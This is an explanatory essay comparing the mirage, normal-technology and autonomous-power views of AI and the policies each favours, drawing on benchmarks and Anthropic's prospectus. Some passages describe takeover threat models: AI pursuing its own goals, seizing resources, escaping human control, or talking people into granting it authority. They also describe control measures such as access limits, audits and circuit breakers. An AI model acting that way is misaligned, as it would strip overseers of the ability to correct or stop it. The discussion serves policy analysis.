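# Mirage, normal technology or autonomous power: three views of where AI is heading and the policies they lead to

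## What are the three views, and where do they part?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do tasks that take people thought, such as translating a letter, playing chess or writing software. Most public attention now goes to large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, draft documents and write code. They became familiar through ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022.

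Governments have to decide what to do about AI while experts disagree about what it will become. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded with proposals for governing AI worldwide. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that Guterres treated the statement as the shared judgement of experts, although experts disagreed about whether AI that transforms society was coming at all, a more basic question than whether advanced AI would do good or harm.

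Three views of where AI is heading recur in arguments about policy: that the promised AI is a mirage, that AI is a normal technology, and that AI may become an autonomous power. Proponents of the second view chose the name "normal technology", while the other two names are labels of convenience.

### What each view claims

Holders of the mirage view think that the general, autonomous or hugely valuable AI that companies promise is not coming, and that believing in it is itself harmful. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They doubt that any computer system could have the abilities companies promise, and they regard language models as machines that produce fluent text statistically, without understanding it (as summarised by Morris, 2026, in *VET*). Critics of this kind object that pursuing the promise consumes money, energy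 and attention, that employers replace staff with systems that do the job worse, and that prejudices in the training data carry over into policing and hiring. The psychologist Gary Marcus holds a narrower version, limited to the current generation of systems. He thinks the present technique will never deliver what companies promise, and would rather see work on systems that encode knowledge and logical rules explicitly.

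The normal-technology view takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet, as a technology that is powerful, even transformative, but slow to take effect and open to human control throughout. They use "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to recommend how people should treat it. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Morris also places in this group, argues that people overrate what a technology will do in the short run and fail to foresee its uses decades later. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain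 that they never meant "mundane" or "predictable" by "normal". They cite the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users' mental health as an effect that surprised most observers.

On the autonomous-power view, AI systems may come to pursue goals of their own and be capable enough to escape or override human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his co-author Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that such a system would end humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has at different times put the chance of that outcome at 10, 20 and 50 percent. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual reasoning: most goals require energy and computing hardware, so a system that pursues almost any goal far enough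 will at some point take resources that people need. The argument does not require the system to hate people. Because the view is about what may happen, someone who puts the risk at one in ten can hold it as sincerely as Yudkowsky, who puts it near certainty.

### Three questions that divide them

The views part over how capable AI will become, how fast capability turns into social effects, and who will hold the power to act.

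| | Mirage view | Normal-technology view | Autonomous-power view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable will AI become? | Useful for some tasks at best; the promised general intelligence does not arrive | Ever more capable, but seldom far ahead of people who use AI themselves | Beyond the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, perhaps soon |
| How fast does capability change society? | Belief in AI does its damage first, whatever the capability | Over decades, at the pace of firms, habits and laws | Perhaps within a few years, once AI speeds up AI research |
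| Who holds the power to act? | The companies and institutions that sell and use AI | People and organisations, provided they maintain their controls | Possibly the AI systems themselves |

Discussions of AI capability usually start with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models count as frontier changes as better ones appear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more advanced stage, in which AI can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A single program could then keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and plan its laboratory experiments, each about as well as the employee who does it now. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, as chess programs already do in chess alone.

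People disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it very differently. Morris requires performance at or above the human level across nearly all tasks. The forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave it a 95 percent chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that definition so weak that we can learn little from the forecast about the effects of AI. They also see a problem with the popular definition of AGI as a system that can do every economically valuable task. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people move on to other work, so AI keeps having new tasks to master before it meets the definition.

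The normal-technology view differs from the mirage view, on which AI progress stalls, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. Interest in their essay surged when GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor told the new readers that they had probably misunderstood the essay, since a weak product was no more evidence for its thesis than a breakthrough the next day would be evidence against it. They do reject the usual idea of superintelligence. They compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and they expect few real tasks to resemble chess, where the human partner has nothing left to add. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interest.

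Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests far more on their answer to the question about speed. They separate invention (a new AI method) from innovation (a product that uses it), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use the product) and diffusion (the technology spreading through firms, institutions and daily life). Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms take up the tool en masse. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor say the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as their essay, often asks them what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) summarises *AI 2027*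 as a scenario in which AI systems overtake humans at virtually every task within two years.

The difference comes largely from recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60 percent chance of reaching this point by 2028. People who expect this to happen think society may get very little time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. A better model may find a candidate drug in an afternoon, but patients still have to take the drug for months before anyone knows whether it works. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves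 recursive self-improvement.

People who hold the mirage view see the timing differently again, because they attribute the harm to belief in AI's abilities. They call AI ineffective and also warn that it will spread too quickly. These claims can both be true, although Morris sees a conflict between them. An employer can replace staff with a system that does their work badly, and the staff still lose their jobs.

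Power is separate from capability. AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal by using tools such as a browser or a code editor, raise the question of power most sharply. Where a chatbot would list the trains to Vienna, an agent compares the fares, fills in the form and buys the ticket. Alignment means getting such a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A navigation app that sends lorries past a primary school because that route is fastest has followed its instructions but done something nobody wanted. Loss of control is much worse. The system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop or correct it, as if the driver were unable to steer off the app's route.

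Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe the feared outcome in two steps, in which greater capability gives an AI system greater power, and greater power leads to loss of control. They write that people who fear superintelligence have little hope of preventing the first step, so they work on alignment, which would make a powerful system safe. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment will do much, and propose instead to withhold power from AI systems by means that engineers already know, such as narrow access rights, audits, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit.

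Narayanan and Kapoor would treat AI much like an accountant who, however brilliant, cannot empty the firm's bank account without the authority to sign. Amadori and colleagues report two replies from the autonomous-power side. One is that a sufficiently clever accountant will talk somebody into signing. The other is that the firm will voluntarily give her the authority, a little at a time, because its competitors have done so with their accountants. Critics on the mirage side would rather ask who employs her, because they think talk of what "the AI" might do draws attention away from the companies that build and sell it.

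Whether people expect to stay in control of AI strongly affects which policies they favor. Those who do lean towards resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whoever has access to AI. Those who fear losing control of a system for good lean more towards non-proliferation, which limits who may build or hold the most capable systems, as states do with weapons-grade uranium.

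### Why few people hold one view whole

The three views are ideal types, a term from sociology for pure cases that make comparison easier. They are useful in the same way that the word "introvert" is useful, although most people are only partly introverted.

People disagree about how far the views can be mixed. Thompson thinks the most urgent disagreements about AI policy come down to whether people regard AI as normal, which suggests a single choice. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that looking for a middle ground between their account and *AI 2027* may produce an inconsistent hodgepodge. Yet in the same guide they say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one without the other. This last point seems closer to how people actually think. Someone may expect offices to take twenty years to reorganise around AI and still worry that an AI agent will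 break into a power company's network next spring.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does not fit neatly into any one of the three views. Morris classes his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes the good that powerful AI could do, as AI hype. Amadori and colleagues place the same essay among forecasts in which AI replaces much human work without overturning the world order. They also list his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, which includes catastrophe caused by deliberate misuse. In a September 2026 survey of the camps, Africanews names him as the chief "doomer" inside the industry.

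The normal-technology view also has unclear boundaries. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, reasonably asks whether "normal" can be the right word if the view allows for gradual progress within a few decades to something very like AGI, with machines able to replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor answer only in part, describing a world with AI far more advanced than today's and saying they do not know what comes after it. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are hard to place because their work resembles two of the views. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they mock forecasters who treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions. That sounds like the mirage view, but their title presents AI as a particular kind of technology, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor.

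### What other maps of the debate add

The three views sort people by what they expect from AI, not by what they want, so they leave out a politically powerful group, those who want AI built as fast as possible. The *AI Triad*, a scheme from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, includes them. It divides the debate into accelerationists, who see AI as a force for progress and growth; safetyists, who fear that it will escape human control; and skeptics, who distrust predictions of both salvation and doom and look at how AI deepens existing inequalities. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) credits the scheme to the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Its best-known accelerationist is the investor Marc Andreessen, who has compared AI to electricity, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. He opposes the kind of regulation they support, which suggests that people who share a forecast can still disagree about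 policy.

The triad's drawback is that it merges the mirage and normal-technology views. Tran counts Narayanan and Kapoor among the skeptics, but they reject that label and write that only people inside "the Silicon Valley bubble" could mistake their view for a skeptical one.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, divide the field similarly, into people who warn of existential risk, accelerationists, and critical scholars of AI. They compared one manifesto from each group (by MIRI, by Andreessen and by the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR) on the future, the social order, the role of science and the room for human choice. One manifesto per group is weak evidence of its members' beliefs, but the comparison does raise a question of values that a forecast leaves aside, namely who wins and who loses. It also shows that DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse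 a harmful system even when it is technically feasible, an option that gets little attention elsewhere.

Superintelligence could also arrive and stay obedient, but only to a few. In what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first gains a military and economic lead that nobody else can overcome. They set it beside the extinction doctrine, in which humanity loses control, and the replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over much human work while states and economies carry on. The dominance doctrine shares the autonomous-power view of how capable AI will become but holds that people keep control of it, a combination found in none of the three views. The replacement doctrine is broad enough to include both Amodei's essay and researchers who think AGI is a long way off. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations concerned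 with the dangers of advanced AI, and their scheme is most detailed on superintelligence. None of its doctrines covers the claim that belief in AGI is itself harmful.

How sure people are of their forecasts also matters. Fisher and Severini split the debate into transformationalists, who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and skeptics, and divide each camp into strong and weak forms. The science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge was a strong transformationalist because he thought superhuman machines were bound to come. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a weak one, thought they were likely if technological trends continue and if superintelligence is feasible at all. A government might reasonably respond differently to those two claims. Narayanan and Kapoor fit this scheme badly, since they expect AI to be transformative and doubt only that the change will be sudden.

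The largest omission from the three views is whether people see AI as good or bad. Morris calls this valence, and also sorts opinions by effectiveness (how well AI works) and trajectory (how fast it improves, spreads and takes effect). In these terms, hype and doom share a forecast of powerful, fast-moving AI and differ only in valence. All three views include optimists and pessimists. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, like Marcus, doubts that today's methods will lead to AGI, yet he expects AI to bring great benefits. People who regard AI as a tool like any other disagree about whether it will make workers richer or just cheaper to employ. According to Amadori and colleagues, many heads of AI companies agree with the pessimists that nobody could control a superintelligence without solving alignment first, but they expect a solution in time. Hinton has called the split between utopians and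 pessimists a matter of disposition, and Fisher and Severini recount that he attributes his own fears to being "mildly depressed".

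## Is advanced AI a mirage?

People who call advanced AI a mirage may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that language models only imitate reasoning, or at least will never lead to AGI. The second is that investors have paid for value that will not appear. The third is that software never acts on its own account, and that talk of AI systems that "decide" or "scheme" hides the companies behind them.

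Nobody has to accept all three, and Bender goes much further than LeCun or Marcus. LeCun regards language models as a dead end, but the Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* (2026) reports that he left Meta and founded a company that is looking for another route to human-level intelligence. Marcus also objects only to the present technique. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he said in December 2025 that AGI could still bring the promised revolution.

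### The case against language models

A language model writes one word at a time. Developers first use computers to work out how words relate to one another in an enormous quantity of text. When a user types a prompt, the model picks a very likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, infers that the meaning of the words cannot matter to the system and that truth plays no part in determining its answers. He compares it to a "stochastic parrot", a phrase Bender and her co-authors coined in 2021 for a machine that strings words together by statistical rules. On this account, a model that drafts a legal brief has learned the form of many briefs, and it produces invented cases by the same process as real ones.

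Rehak also explains why people see more in these systems than he does. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's own words into stock questions. He was astonished that people credited it with empathy and a personality.

Marcus relies more on the mistakes that models make. In Communications of the ACM in 2025, he drew on an experiment in which researchers at Apple gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The models failed once the puzzles grew long enough. They did no better when the researchers gave them the procedure and asked them only to follow it. Herbert Simon had already solved the puzzle with a computer program in 1957. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, told Marcus that people have limits too, but that the models' working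 mattered more to him because it did not look logical.

LeCun's argument is about what text leaves out. As Yang (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reports, he compares a model's training data with what a small child sees. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word) at about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A child of four has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

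16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

In four years, a person takes in about as much raw data through sight as nearly all the public text on the internet contains. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

The arithmetic is right, but it is doubtful how much follows from it. Most of what the eye takes in repeats what it took in a moment before, and people blind from birth are no less intelligent for having missed it, so the volume of data is unlikely to be what matters. LeCun's argument is stronger when he points to particular things that machines still cannot do. In February 2026 he said that no robot could yet do what a cat can do.

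### What the test scores show

In late 2025 the skeptics had reason to feel confident. Marcus cited the disappointing GPT-5 and an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that AGI was a decade away. He also noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly refuted an OpenAI researcher's claims about AI and mathematics. Marcus wrote that anyone who thought the current approach was close to AGI was delusional.

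ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures something close to what LeCun says language models cannot do. Its small game-like worlds come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experimenting, so remembered text is of little help. People can solve every world. When the test came out, every frontier model scored below 1 percent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, or 99 percent with a different harness, the software that passes the model the state of the game and manages its notes. ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare models because the higher one depends on features that OpenAI designed.

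Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that this looks like a genuine advance. He was especially pleased by ARC Prize's finding that Astra writes a compact symbolic description of each world, including details such as which control moves which mechanism. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit models of this kind. He denies that the score proves AGI and expects Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He also points out that outsiders know little about how the system works or how robust the new ability is.

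So Marcus can say that he was right. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he maintains that pure language models will never reach AGI and that the big companies have quietly begun adding symbolic methods to theirs. That may well be true, but it makes his claim much narrower than it used to sound. A government that wants to know what machines will be able to do has little reason to care whether an engineer would still call them language models. LeCun's claim is harder to defend. He said in February 2026 that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions and that language models cannot do this. Playing an unknown game well requires such predictions, though a puzzle on a screen is far simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

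According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, LeCun has described a language model as a giant memory with a retrieval system, which does not invent solutions. FrontierMath Tier 4, a test by the research group Epoch AI, contains a few dozen unpublished mathematical problems that are hard enough to occupy a specialist for weeks, each with a definite answer that a program can check. The best models solved about one in twenty when Epoch released the tier in July 2025, and far more a year later. Retrieval alone does not explain these results well. *The Three AI Pills* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the question of whether AI would make mathematical breakthroughs on its own was settled long ago. LeCun now grants that the models are strong in code, mathematics and law, where much of the reasoning is done in language.

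The parrot argument is also out of date on how developers train these models. Besides training them to predict text, developers now set them problems, have a program check the answers, and adjust the models towards whatever produced the correct ones. Truth therefore helps determine what a model writes, at least where somebody can check it. This probably explains why Marcus expects Astra to perform best in "verifiable domains".

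METR, a research organisation in California, tries to measure how long a task an AI model can manage. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that this figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, at nearly five hours, and horizons have lengthened further since.

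A 50 percent chance of success is a generous standard, however. At an 80 percent success rate, METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 falls to under half an hour. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic wants Claude to handle assignments that take weeks. Suppose such an assignment has ten stages and the agent gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It will get all ten right in about one attempt in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If a program can detect the mistake, the agent can try again and lose only a little computing time, but a mistake that a client finds six months later does much more damage.

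Benchmarks have other weaknesses, most of which make models look more capable than they are. Designers tend to choose problems that current models can partly solve, because a test that every model fails cannot rank them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath problems and has access to many of them. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 36 points although the model is the same. Passing an exam is also different from doing a job. An essayist in Persuasion observes that a machine may pass the bar exam, which is largely a test of recall, without being competent to practise law. Skeptics' evidence goes out of date, which makes models look less capable than they are. Mowshowitz complains that skeptics cite studies that were obsolete before publication and remember the failings of models that nobody uses any more.

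It has become very hard to maintain that the best models only imitate. It is much less clear whether their success carries over to work that a program can't grade, and Marcus has a fairer test of this than most. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about AI's future performance on ten tasks. As far as Marcus knew in September 2026, no system had yet succeeded at any of them.

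### Is "general intelligence" a mistake?

Some critics object to the idea of AGI itself, so they would not accept any test score as evidence for it. Milton Mueller, who works on internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes this case in *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He finds three connected fallacies in the scenarios where AGI destroys humanity. His research group, the Internet Governance Project (2024), listed them when he published an earlier version of the article. The first is limitless generality, the idea that a machine could have all-purpose intelligence like a person's but without limits. The second is anthropomorphism, which credits machines with human goals, desires and an urge to survive. The third is omnipotence, the belief that superior calculation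 brings power over the world.

Others agree with Mueller about generality. The essay in Persuasion argues that intelligence is a judgement, like beauty, and can't be measured on one scale. A 2026 essay in Prospect describes AGI as an arbitrary mix of technically feasible and commercially useful abilities that leaves out empathy. LeCun adds that people aren't general either. He says we think we are because we can only imagine problems we understand.

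All this is a good reason to distrust forecasts of when "AGI" will arrive, but it gives little reason to expect that machines will stay harmless or worthless. A program that found and exploited software flaws better than any person would matter a great deal even if it could not do simple household tasks.

The objection to omnipotence is stronger. An AI system cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own, as Malone notes in the university's account of Mueller's article. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on much the same distinction between intelligence and power. But the limit Mueller describes protects people only while they keep the system away from the means to act, and companies are connecting AI agents to bank accounts, code and laboratory equipment. The argument that almost any goal requires energy and hardware was meant to avoid anthropomorphism, since it doesn't assume that AI has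 an urge to survive.

### Who gains from the promise

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of why so many people invest in AGI if it is such a poor concept. It argues that AGI attracts "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Hardly anyone can check that promise now, so attention and investment keep coming, whereas ordinary hype fades when the product it is attached to disappoints.

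Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the vagueness of AGI is useful. Investors with different hopes can back the same company because nobody agrees on what "general" means, and promoters can present AGI as a cure for disease one day and a threat to humanity the next because nobody can say what it would be for. The predicted arrival dates also shift. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke in September 2024 of "a few thousand days" to superintelligence and four months later said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks this makes AGI seem close enough to justify urgent investment but too distant for anyone to hold its promoters to account. Even its value is uncertain. He cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits.

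The promise of advanced AI helps companies raise money. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, citing AGI research as one purpose, in what was then the largest funding round by any private technology company. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the promise of transformative effects is central to the companies' sales pitch.

Belsunces Gonçalves sees the same promise influencing regulation. When executives testify to legislatures, propose safety frameworks and sign open letters, they help decide which dangers the rules will address. Talk of an arms race with China turns their companies into strategic assets. Altman also sells a remedy through another of his ventures, Worldcoin, an identity system for a world full of AI. Bender complains in Prospect that the news media treat people from the industry as experts and listen to them in awe, whether they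 are hopeful or terrified, but label critics as skeptics. Researchers may have different priorities from executives. When the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, polled experts, 77 percent preferred working on systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly, according to Tech Policy Press. The figure measures what they want to work on, though, and some of them may still think AGI is possible.

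The theory is a persuasive account of incentives but a much weaker reason to disbelieve the forecasts, because AI companies would have an interest in predicting advanced AI whether or not it was coming. The theory also covers both executives who ask for regulation and investors who fight it, so it is hard to think of anything a technology company could do that would count against it. Some forecasts can also be checked against a date. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds that AGI would arrive by 2028, which is no longer far away.

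LeCun shares the hype theorists' low opinion of the warnings but disagrees about how they affect business. He calls the claim that AI could kill everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He accuses Amodei of delusion rather than salesmanship. He and the hype theorists may both be partly right, because the warnings could attract investors and customers who want the most powerful product and also frighten the voters who will decide how strictly to regulate it.

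### Is the money real?

Much of the best financial evidence comes from the Form S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026. A company must submit this prospectus before it sells shares to the American public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) leads with that revenue, earned in the first half of the year, and a net loss of $80.7 billion.

Most of Anthropic's loss has little to do with running the business, so it is weaker evidence of a bubble than it looks. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge. Anthropic had taken money from investors in return for notes that they can convert into shares. When the company's valuation rises, those notes become more expensive to honour, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. The operating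 loss, which excludes this charge, is a better guide to how the business is doing.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss | Do US rules require an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.0 billion | $8.3 billion | Yes |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $42.0 billion | Yes |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $693 million | $80.7 billion | No |

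The half-year figures, on which any argument about 2026 depends, therefore deserve a little more caution than the annual ones, and two other figures deserve much more. Anthropic reports an "adjusted" operating profit of $1.6 billion for the half-year, which leaves out costs that standard accounting includes. It also reportedly told prospective investors that third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion, which is outside the filing's half-year accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026).

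Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, its largest cost, in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of revenue. In the first half of 2025 it spent $2.3 billion, about twice its revenue. In the second quarter of 2026 the company made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters that the filing covers, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. This spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody wants the product.

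IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $265.6 billion on computing and infrastructure through June 2030. Spread evenly over four years, that is about $66 billion a year. If revenue in every quarter matched the $16.8 billion reported for the third, it would total about $67 billion a year, which would leave almost nothing for salaries or anything else. The company therefore has to keep growing fast, but it warns in its prospectus that growth may slow and that a fairly small number of customers provide much of its revenue.

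Anthropic is also only one company, and others own most of the data centres. Khaleej Times reports that investors worldwide are selling AI shares because they doubt that the trillions spent on data centres and chips will pay off quickly. It adds that Meta still hopes to raise up to $95 billion by issuing shares. OpenAI keeps postponing its stock-market listing, so outsiders have to judge it by revenue figures that it announces or reporters obtain, with no published audited accounts to check them against.

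In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) says he thinks the AI bubble has started to burst. He has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. He reasons that companies using similar techniques and data cannot keep a lead for long, so they cut prices until little profit remains. By his figures, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 29 percent in the six months to mid-November 2026, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 54 percent. Investors' valuation of Anthropic had dropped from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Nvidia finances many of its own customers, so trouble at one company can quickly spread to the others. In Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’* (2026), he compares OpenAI to WeWork, the office-rental company whose planned stock-market listing collapsed in 2019. He also admits that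 the high valuations lasted far longer than he had expected.

But if competition drives prices down as Marcus describes, sellers and their shareholders lose, while customers get a useful product at a low price. Investors in British railways lost fortunes in the 1840s on lines that trains still use. A crash in AI shares would show that investors had paid too much, but it would be weak evidence about whether the software works. Marcus also cites discouraging studies on whether the firms that buy AI gain from it, but that is a separate question about adoption.

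The prediction that AI companies would find few paying customers has proved wrong, at least for Anthropic. But investors may well have overpaid, and this became more plausible in the last months of 2026.

### Who acts when software acts?

By Rehak's strict definition, an agent needs its own intention, an internal representation of its situation, the ability to act otherwise, a moment of conscious decision, and responsibility. He argues that AI systems get their goals from outside and that their answers vary because developers built in a random element. He regards these systems as complicated tools, and argues that calling them independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that program, buy and use them for their own purposes.

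Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, is more worried about misplaced trust. He argues that people who believe a machine is a few years from superhuman intelligence will use it today in jobs for which it is far too brittle, and will overlook how companies set its goals and biases. He wants people who work on AI policy to study the Chevrolet Corvair, an American car of the 1960s with an unsafe design. People blamed the manufacturer rather than the car, and the case led to changes in how manufacturers build cars.

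Benchmark scores cannot settle whether AI systems meet Rehak's conditions, because they measure how often a system reaches the right result, while the conditions concern how it gets there and who answers for it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and hardly anyone concluded that it had intentions. Rehak could consistently call a system a tool even if it scored 100 percent on every existing test. A low score would not rule out intentions either, since toddlers have intentions and would do very badly on a mathematics benchmark such as FrontierMath.

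Rehak's definition has weak spots. Employees also get many of their goals from outside, and developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. They choose a training process and find out afterwards what it has produced. Rehak attributes the stock market crashes caused by high-frequency trading programs to complex randomness or error, without any intention. He is surely right about the intention, but the worry about loss of control requires only that a system can do damage faster than people can stop it, whether or not it has an inner life. LeCun is therefore less reassuring than he intends when he says that the agents in the 2026 incidents did what they had been asked to do in badly designed enclosures.

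Rehak's point about responsibility is much stronger, and Anthropic's prospectus supports it. Franzen reports that the company, which sells agents, warns investors that nobody yet knows when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation that deploys it, or whether contractual limits on liability will hold up. The law has therefore not settled who will pay for agents' mistakes. The company also warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace.

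The evidence from 2026 has most weakened the argument that language models are merely parrots and the prediction that customers would not pay for AI. Marcus and LeCun can still defend their narrower claims about pure language models and text alone, though partly because the leading systems are no longer pure language models or limited to text. Doubts about long unsupervised work and share prices remain reasonable. The objection that talk of AI agents hides the companies behind them does not depend on AI being weak. If anything, it matters more as the systems improve, because a company can more easily shift blame onto a machine that seems competent.

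## Will AI spread like earlier technologies?

Companies can sell billions of dollars' worth of AI while most workplaces carry on much as before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to continue for years, based on how earlier technologies spread. Their forecast does not depend on AI being weak, because even a very capable system changes little until people build products around it, learn to use them and rearrange their work.

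### What "normal" means

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe today's AI as a tool and predict that people will stay in control while its largest effects take decades. This prediction is their median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. They also make a recommendation, based on their belief that AI's future depends on human choices and not only on the technology.

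A reader can accept the description of today's AI and still reject the forecast. The recommendation makes the forecast harder to test. If people lost control of an AI system, Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, perhaps correctly, that someone had failed to maintain the controls they recommended.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor place their expectations for AI's effect on work at the more aggressive end of the range among economists, although many people take "normal" to mean minor. They admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but they wanted one that set them apart from people who expect superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides of a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan compares the coming change in work with the Industrial Revolution and expects it to be very large but to take a long time.

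### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan assigns each of the four stages, from invention to diffusion, its own speed limits and its own kind of evidence.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How researchers track it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A large language model | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | A product has to work reliably in daily use | Studies of how much a product improves people's work |
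| Adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and some mistakes are dangerous | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person as a matter of course | Organisations, laws and habits have to change | Economic statistics |

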